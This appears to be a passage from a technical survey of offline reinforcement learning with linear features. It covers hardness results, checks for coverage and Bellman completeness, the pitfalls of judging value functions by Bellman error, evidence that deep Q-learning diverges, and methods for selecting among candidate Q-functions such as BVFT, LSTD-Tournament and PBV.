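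A gap and a simulator make the problem easy. The learner starts at the last step, where the rewards are noisy labels of $Q^*$. Once it has estimated every value to within half the gap, its greedy action is exactly optimal. It can then move back one step and get labels there by following the optimal policy for the rest of the run, so no error carries over between steps. If the gap is $\Delta$ and returns lie between 0 and $H$, each step takes about $d^2H^2/\Delta^2$ runs, ignoring logarithms. For $d=20$, $H=10$ and $\Delta=0.5$, that is 160,000 runs per step.

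Ke and colleagues list the other known positive results for linear $Q^*$. One extends the result for a gap plus a simulator to local simulators. Online learners succeed if the rewards, transitions and starting state are deterministic. With a gap, the rewards may be random. In the construction above, deterministic transitions would let the agent reach the last step without risking an early end to the episode.

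An agent could replace a choice among six million actions with 23 binary choices, but the values of these intermediate choices would also have to be linear in the features. Weisz, Szepesvári and György proved in 2021 that the problem can remain exponentially hard, even with a simulator, when the number of actions is only of order $\min(d^{1/4},H^{1/2})$. If the number of actions is fixed and the transitions are deterministic, a method called TensorPlan needs polynomially many simulator queries.

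Another helpful assumption is that the optimal state values $V^*$ are also linear in known features. Du and colleagues proved in 2021 that polynomially many online episodes are then enough. The condition must hold in every state, including states that no policy can reach. In the construction, $V^*$ equals $v_i^\top v_*+1/2$, which is linear in $v_i$ and a constant, in every state except $*$, which the agent never enters.

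Even then, computation remains hard unless NP = RP. Kane, Liu and colleagues proved this in 2022 by turning a logical formula into a decision process with deterministic transitions, a constant number of actions and linear $Q^*$ and $V^*$. In 2023, Liu, Mahajan and colleagues derived a stronger lower bound on running time, exponential in the number of features and the horizon, from the randomized Exponential Time Hypothesis, which states that even randomized algorithms need exponential time to solve 3-SAT, a standard problem about logical formulas. *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), from the AI company Anthropic, refutes the hypothesis with a deterministic algorithm and a computer-checked proof. The stronger bound therefore no longer follows, but the result based on NP and RP still stands, because a subexponential algorithm can still take far longer than polynomial time.

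## Testing the conditions on real data

Someone with a dataset, a feature map $\phi$ and a value estimate cannot verify every condition in the theorems, but can detect many failures by computing a few matrices and regressions. The user should first set aside part of the data for checking, keeping each trajectory whole because neighbouring transitions are dependent. It also helps to recompute each check on many resampled sets of trajectories. If a check passes on some sets and fails on others, the dataset is too small for it.

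### Checks on the feature matrices

The first group of checks needs only $\Sigma$, $\Sigma_{\mathrm{cr}}$ and the covariance matrix $\Sigma'$ of the next features $\phi(s',\pi)$.

The eigenvalues of $\Sigma$ show which feature directions the data contain. Features should first be put on comparable scales, since changing a feature's units from kilograms to grams multiplies its variance by a million. An eigenvalue near zero can mean that two features duplicate each other, which is harmless, or that the data lack a direction the policy uses. The user can tell these cases apart by checking whether the next features or the starting features $\phi_0$ have a component along that eigenvector.

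An estimator can be unstable even when the data cover the feature space well. In *Instabilities of Offline RL with Pre-Trained Neural Representation*, Wang, Salakhutdinov and colleagues (2021) simulated 200 noiseless transitions with 100 random Gaussian features and $\gamma=0.99$, choosing the rewards so that $Q^\pi$ was exactly linear. With this sample size and dimension, the eigenvalues of $\Sigma$ lie roughly between 0.09 and 2.9, so the data cover every direction. The error of FQE still grew exponentially over 100 rounds.

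The second check measures how far the policy moves away from the data in one step:

$$C_1=\lambda_{\max}\big(\Sigma^{-1/2}\Sigma'\Sigma^{-1/2}\big).$$

Wang and colleagues prove that, even without completeness, FQE needs only polynomially many samples if $C_1<1/\gamma^2$, the data cover the starting features and $Q^\pi$ is linear. The limit on $C_1$ is only 1.11 for $\gamma=0.95$ and 1.02 for $\gamma=0.99$, so $C_1$ exceeds it on most off-policy datasets. FQE is then safe only if completeness or some other favorable property of the problem holds.

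To measure coverage over many steps, a user can estimate the density ratio $w$ between the policy and the data, then compute the effective sample size

$$n\,\frac{(\text{mean of }w)^2}{\text{mean of }w^2}.$$

In the two-state example at $\gamma=0.95$, the ratios are 0.1 and 1.9, so the effective size is 55% of $n$. *Model Selection for Off-Policy Evaluation via Bellman Tournaments* (van der Laan, Syrgkanis and Kallus, 2026) suggests discarding estimated ratios whose effective size is below 1% or 5% of the data. A large effective size does not show that the estimated ratio is right, because an estimate that equals 1 everywhere has the largest possible effective size whatever the policy.

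For FQE, the growth factor is the spectral radius of $M=\gamma\Sigma^{-1}\Sigma_{\mathrm{cr}}$. A value below 1 guarantees convergence but not a small error along the way. After $T$ rounds, the error is the initial error multiplied by $M^T$, plus the regression error of one round multiplied by $I+M+\dots+M^{T-1}$. Suppose that $\Sigma=I$ and

$$M=\begin{pmatrix}0.9&10\\0&0.9\end{pmatrix}.$$

The spectral radius of $M$ is 0.9, but the upper right entry of $M^t$ is $10t\cdot0.9^{t-1}$, which reaches 39 at round 10 before it shrinks. It therefore helps to plot the norm of $\Sigma^{1/2}M^t\Sigma^{-1/2}$ against $t$ as well. In fitted Q-iteration, the greedy policy changes between rounds, and so does $M$, so checking the final greedy policy can reveal a problem but cannot rule one out.

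For LSTDQ, the smallest singular value of $A$ is a poor check because it depends on the scale of the features. The smallest singular value of

$$I-\gamma\,\Sigma^{-1/2}\Sigma_{\mathrm{cr}}\Sigma^{-1/2}$$

does not change under any invertible linear change of the features. On-policy data give at least $1-\gamma$, which makes this a natural reference point. A much smaller value means that LSTDQ can amplify noise more than it would on-policy. The coverage $\hat C_\phi$ then shows whether the starting features point in a direction where this matters.

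In the two-state example, the checks disagree with each other:

| Check | Good value | $\gamma=0.83$ | $\gamma=0.95$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest eigenvalue of $\Sigma$ | well above 0 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| One-step shift $C_1$ | below $1/\gamma^2$ | 1.6 (limit 1.45) | 1.6 (limit 1.11) |
| FQE growth factor | below 1 | 0.996 | 1.14 |
| LSTDQ singular value | at least $1-\gamma$ | 0.004 (on-policy 0.17) | 0.14 (on-policy 0.05) |

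At $\gamma=0.83$, FQE converges but multiplies the regression error by 250, and LSTDQ has the same problem. At $\gamma=0.95$, FQE diverges while LSTDQ works well.

None of these four checks uses the rewards, so none can detect a $Q^\pi$ that is not linear in the features.

### Testing Bellman completeness

For a fixed policy, $d+1$ regressions are enough to test completeness. The backup of a linear function is the expected reward plus a weighted sum of the expected next features, so the class is complete if the expected reward and the expectation of each coordinate of $\phi(s',\pi)$ are linear in $\phi(s,a)$.

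A single regression cannot show whether this is true, because a large held-out error may come from noise in the labels. The user should fit the same labels with both the linear class and a richer one, such as boosted trees or a neural network. Both held-out errors contain the same noise variance, so their difference estimates how much worse the linear class fits the backup.

In the two-state example at $\gamma=0.95$, with added reward noise of variance 1, the backup of the feature is 1.9 in both states, while the best linear fit is 1.14 in the first and 2.28 in the second. The held-out squared error is therefore about 1.36 for the linear class and 1.00 for a table with one value per state. With 1,000 held-out transitions, the standard error of the difference is about 0.04, so the misfit of 0.36 is easy to detect.

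Small misfits in many coordinates can add up when the weights are large, so the test should also cover the backups of the value estimate and of the functions from earlier FQE rounds. In fitted Q-iteration, the maximum over actions makes the backup nonlinear in the weights, so testing a fixed list of functions is not enough. The practical substitute is to test the functions from each round and some random functions near them.

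The features fail the test if the richer class's held-out error is lower by several standard errors. Adding features may help, but the user then has to repeat the whole test. Passing is weaker evidence than failing, because the richer class may miss the same pattern. The test also averages over the data, so a misfit confined to 1% of the pairs can go unnoticed even if the policy visits those pairs most of the time.

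Steier recommends a simpler test, which is to fit value functions by ridge regression on data from a random policy and check whether the held-out Bellman residuals grow with the horizon. Growth may indicate misspecification, but residuals computed from single next states also include the variance of the next state's value. That variance can grow with the number of remaining steps even when the class is complete, so the comparison with a richer class is still necessary.

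LSTDQ needs only a linear $Q^\pi$, not completeness. A user with whole trajectories can test this condition for the logging policy by regressing the discounted logged returns on the features, again with a richer class for comparison. Testing it for other policies requires reweighting the returns, which works only over short horizons.

### Why a small Bellman error can hide a large value error

Users often judge a value function by its average Bellman error on the data. Fujimoto, Meger and colleagues (2022), in *Why Should I Trust You, Bellman?*, gave two reasons this fails, even without noise in the transitions.

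First, errors on the two sides of the Bellman equation can cancel. If an estimate is too high by $c$ everywhere, the Bellman error is only $(1-\gamma)c$. At $\gamma=0.99$, an estimate that is 100 too high everywhere has a Bellman error of 1. An estimate that is off by 1 in a random direction at each state-action pair has about the same average absolute Bellman error. At this $\gamma$, if the average absolute Bellman error along the policy's own path is 1, the average value error can be anything from 0.5 to 100.

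Second, the data may contain no transitions from the next state, as in the earlier problem where every logged transition goes from A to B. In that problem, every weight satisfies the Bellman equation exactly on the data, however wrong the values are.

Fujimoto and colleagues tested both effects on five simulated robots with deterministic dynamics. The target policy was a trained expert, and the data came from noisy versions of it. At noise level 0.5, for example, half the actions were uniformly random and the rest were the expert's actions plus Gaussian noise with standard deviation 0.5. They compared Bellman residual minimization with FQE, using neural networks for both. The value errors below are fractions of the average true value.

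| HalfCheetah data | Residual minimization: Bellman error | Value error | FQE: Bellman error | Value error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On-policy | 0.96 | 0.03 | 39 | 0.03 |
| Noise 0.1 | 2.02 | 0.36 | 1,376 | 0.13 |
| Noise 0.5 | 0.09 | 0.50 | 144 | 0.25 |

As the noise rose from 0.1 to 0.5, the Bellman error of residual minimization fell by a factor of 22 while its value error grew. On every off-policy dataset, FQE had a far higher Bellman error than residual minimization but a lower value error. The Bellman error was still informative among functions trained by the same algorithm and evaluated on on-policy data, where it correlated strongly with the value error.

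Later work by van der Laan and colleagues still uses the Bellman equation, but multiplies the Bellman error of a candidate $Q_i$ by its value error $Q_i-Q^\pi$ before averaging, so that errors of different sign are no longer misleading. For on-policy data, this average is at least $1-\gamma$ times the mean squared value error. The value error is unknown, but differences between candidates can be used instead, as the last part of this section explains.

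### Pre-trained features under distribution shift

In 2021, Wang and colleagues tested whether the instability predicted by theory also occurs with good features. They trained agents online on six standard control tasks and took the final policy as the target. They used the last hidden layer of the trained value network as $\phi$, which should therefore represent the target policy's values well. Each dataset combined a million transitions from the target policy with either 0.5, 1 or 2 million from random trajectories or a million from a weaker policy.

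More data made LSTD's estimates worse. The table shows their root-mean-square error, averaged over five repetitions. The true values were about 321 for Hopper and 337 for Walker2d.

| Random data added | Hopper | Walker2d |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.2 | 13.9 |
| 0.5 million | 9.4 | 32.7 |
| 1 million | 13.2 | 45.6 |
| 2 million | 16.9 | 67.8 |

FQE also got worse, and in some cases its error grew exponentially with the number of rounds. When the extra data came from weaker policies, Wang and colleagues compared FQE's error with the difference in value between the target policy and the weaker one. The error was larger than this difference in 19 of 24 cases and exceeded 1,000 in nine, so FQE usually could not have identified the better policy. Random Fourier features, which are not learned, gave similar results.

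These results were optimistic in one respect, because Wang and colleagues chose the regularization strength that gave the smallest true error, which is impossible with only a fixed dataset. At least a third of every dataset came from the target policy, so the density ratio was at most 3. With a complete class, a ratio of 3 would increase the error bound by a factor of only about 1.7. The errors grew much more than this, which suggests that the features were not Bellman complete, even though they came from a network trained on the same task.

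### How often deep Q-learning diverges

van Hasselt, Doron and colleagues (2018), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning and the Deadly Triad*, ran 336 variants of deep Q-learning on 57 Atari games, three times each. Rewards lay between $-1$ and 1 and $\gamma$ was 0.99, so no true value could exceed 100. They counted a run as "soft divergence" if any estimate went beyond that limit.

Value estimates stayed bounded in every run, but soft divergence was common. It occurred in 61% of the runs with plain Q-learning labels. Double Q-learning, in which the current network picks the next action and a frozen copy evaluates it, reduced the rate to about 10%. Swapping the two networks' roles gave 33%, so both the frozen copy and the separation of choice from evaluation helped. With plain Q-learning, soft divergence occurred in 21% of runs when labels summed ten rewards before using an estimate, compared with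 94% when they used one reward. Replaying transitions with large errors more often, which moves the data further from the agent's own behaviour, raised the rate from 52% to 77%.

Estimates often rose above a million and then returned to a plausible range. Van Hasselt and colleagues reproduced this by adding a second weight $u$ to the two-state example, which made the values $\theta(1+u)$ and $\theta(2+u)$. The values first grew and then converged to zero. The extra weight lets the class represent any two different values, so it is nearly a table. In the Atari games, however, larger networks were slightly less stable with plain Q-learning (67% against 53%), although they played better. Runs with soft divergence generally scored lower.

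These runs collected new data as they learned, which lets an agent discover that an action it overvalued is bad, but an agent learning from a fixed dataset can't correct itself this way. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Model Selection for Off-policy Evaluation*, found in preliminary tests that FQE often diverges when it evaluates policies trained with conservative Q-learning, a pessimistic deep method.

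The growth factor of a frozen last layer does not describe a network whose layers are all trained. In *Towards Characterizing Divergence in Deep Q-Learning*, Achiam, Knight and Abbeel (2019) approximated the change in all Q-values after one update to the whole network, and asked whether this approximate update is a contraction in the maximum norm. An algorithm they based on this condition trained stably on simulated robots without target networks.

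### Choosing between candidate value functions

A user who has run FQE with several networks and learning rates must choose among the resulting Q-functions. In supervised learning, they could pick the one with the lowest held-out error. The corresponding quantity here is the squared TD error, which has the same bias as single-sample Bellman residual minimization. Estimating the true Bellman error requires a separate regression for each candidate, and that regression has its own settings to tune.

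Batch value-function tournament (BVFT), from *Batch Value-function Approximation with Only Realizability* (2020), avoids both problems by comparing candidates in pairs. For candidates $Q_i$ and $Q_j$, it groups all state-action pairs to which both functions assign nearly the same values. If either candidate is correct, functions that are constant on these groups can represent the true value function. BVFT replaces the labels in each group by their average, measures the distance from $Q_i$ to these averages, and records the largest distance over all $j$. It then selects the candidate whose largest distance is smallest. *Towards Hyperparameter-free Policy Selection for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) shows that the computation is exact and takes about $m^2n$ operations for $m$ candidates and $n$ transitions.

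BVFT can create too many groups for the available data. If values lie between 0 and 10 and BVFT rounds them to the nearest 0.1, two functions can create 10,000 groups. With a few thousand transitions, most groups contain a single label, so the group's average is the label itself and the score becomes the squared TD error again. BVFT's guarantee requires a sample size that grows as $1/\epsilon^4$ for a target error $\epsilon$.

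Liu and colleagues replace the groups with LSTDQ. They use the two candidates as two features, so if either is correct, $Q^\pi$ is linear in them. Each candidate should then satisfy the LSTDQ equations if it is the correct one. Over all $m$ candidates, this gives the score

$$\max_{k}\Big|\frac1n\sum Q_k(s,a)\big(Q_i(s,a)-r-\gamma Q_i(s',\pi)\big)\Big|,$$

and the candidate with the lowest score wins. They call the method LSTD-Tournament.

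In the earlier example, a state leads to $u$ or $v$ with equal probability, and the true values of $u$ and $v$ are 1 and 0. One candidate is correct, and the other assigns them 0.84 and 0.16. Both give the first state its true value of 0.475. The squared TD error is 0.075 for the correct candidate and 0.052 for the other, so choosing the candidate with the lower error selects the wrong one. With unlimited data, the tournament score is 0 for the correct candidate and 0.053 for the other. With 200 held-out transitions, the noise in the correct candidate's score is only about 0.01.

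The guarantee for LSTD-Tournament has a $1/\epsilon^2$ rate, but its constants are large. The error in the policy's value is at most

$$\max_{i\ne i^*}\frac{24V_{\max}^3}{\sigma_{\min}(A_{i,i^*})}\sqrt{\frac{\ln(8m/\delta)}{n}},$$

where $Q_{i^*}$ is the correct candidate and $A_{i,i^*}$ is the LSTDQ matrix for the pair. With 15 candidates, values up to 10, $\delta=0.05$ and a singular value of 1, an error of 1 takes 4.5 billion held-out transitions. The bound also gets worse when two candidates are nearly identical, although choosing the wrong one then matters little.

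In practice the method works with far less data. Liu and colleagues tested it on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, with 15 candidates and 3,200 transitions. Each candidate was the value function for a simulator with different gravity or noise, estimated from 128 simulated runs per state-action pair. One of the simulators was the true environment. LSTD-Tournament was the most reliable selector. Some other selectors did better in particular environments but failed badly when the true environment changed. BVFT mostly selected the same candidates as the squared TD error. For most methods, errors grew as Liu and colleagues replaced data from the target policy with data from a very different policy.

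Van der Laan and colleagues' pairwise Bellman validation (PBV) uses the differences $h_{ij}=Q_i-Q_j$ in place of $Q_k$. If $Q_j$ is correct, $h_{ij}$ is exactly the value error of $Q_i$. The score subtracts a penalty that grows with the size of $h_{ij}$, so that a very bad $Q_j$ cannot make a good $Q_i$ look bad. The error bound holds even when all candidates are somewhat wrong, and it does not get worse when two are nearly identical. The bound requires a condition on the dynamics and the data that always holds on-policy but can fail under distribution shift. A variant that weights the transitions by an estimated density ratio removes this condition.

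The table shows the average error in the policy's value with 3,200 held-out transitions. The Hopper errors are in units of return. The DeepOPE benchmark covers 220 combinations of robot, dataset and target policy, each with 60 candidate FQE networks. Its errors are fractions of the range between the best and worst policies.

| Selector | Hopper | Hopper, poor coverage | DeepOPE |
|---|---|---|---|
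| PBV | 1.78 | 5.26 | 0.599 |
| PBV, weighted | 2.31 | 5.25 | 0.598 |
| LSTD-Tournament | 2.46 | 6.50 | 0.587 |
| Squared TD error | 6.75 | 12.02 | 0.733 |

On Hopper, where one candidate is correct, the pairwise methods reduce the error of the squared TD criterion by about half or more. On DeepOPE they reduce it by only about a fifth, and the remaining error is about 60% of the range, too large to rank most policies. Part of this error may come from the candidates, since a selector cannot do better than the best one. Weighting helped more when van der Laan and colleagues ensured that about a tenth of the logged trajectories came from the target policy. Weighted PBV then had a lower average error than both unweighted PBV and LSTD-Tournament at every sample size they tried.

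The selected candidate may be inaccurate even if its score is low, because every candidate may have errors that can't be detected from the data. In the problem with data only from A, for example, every multiple of the feature scores exactly zero.
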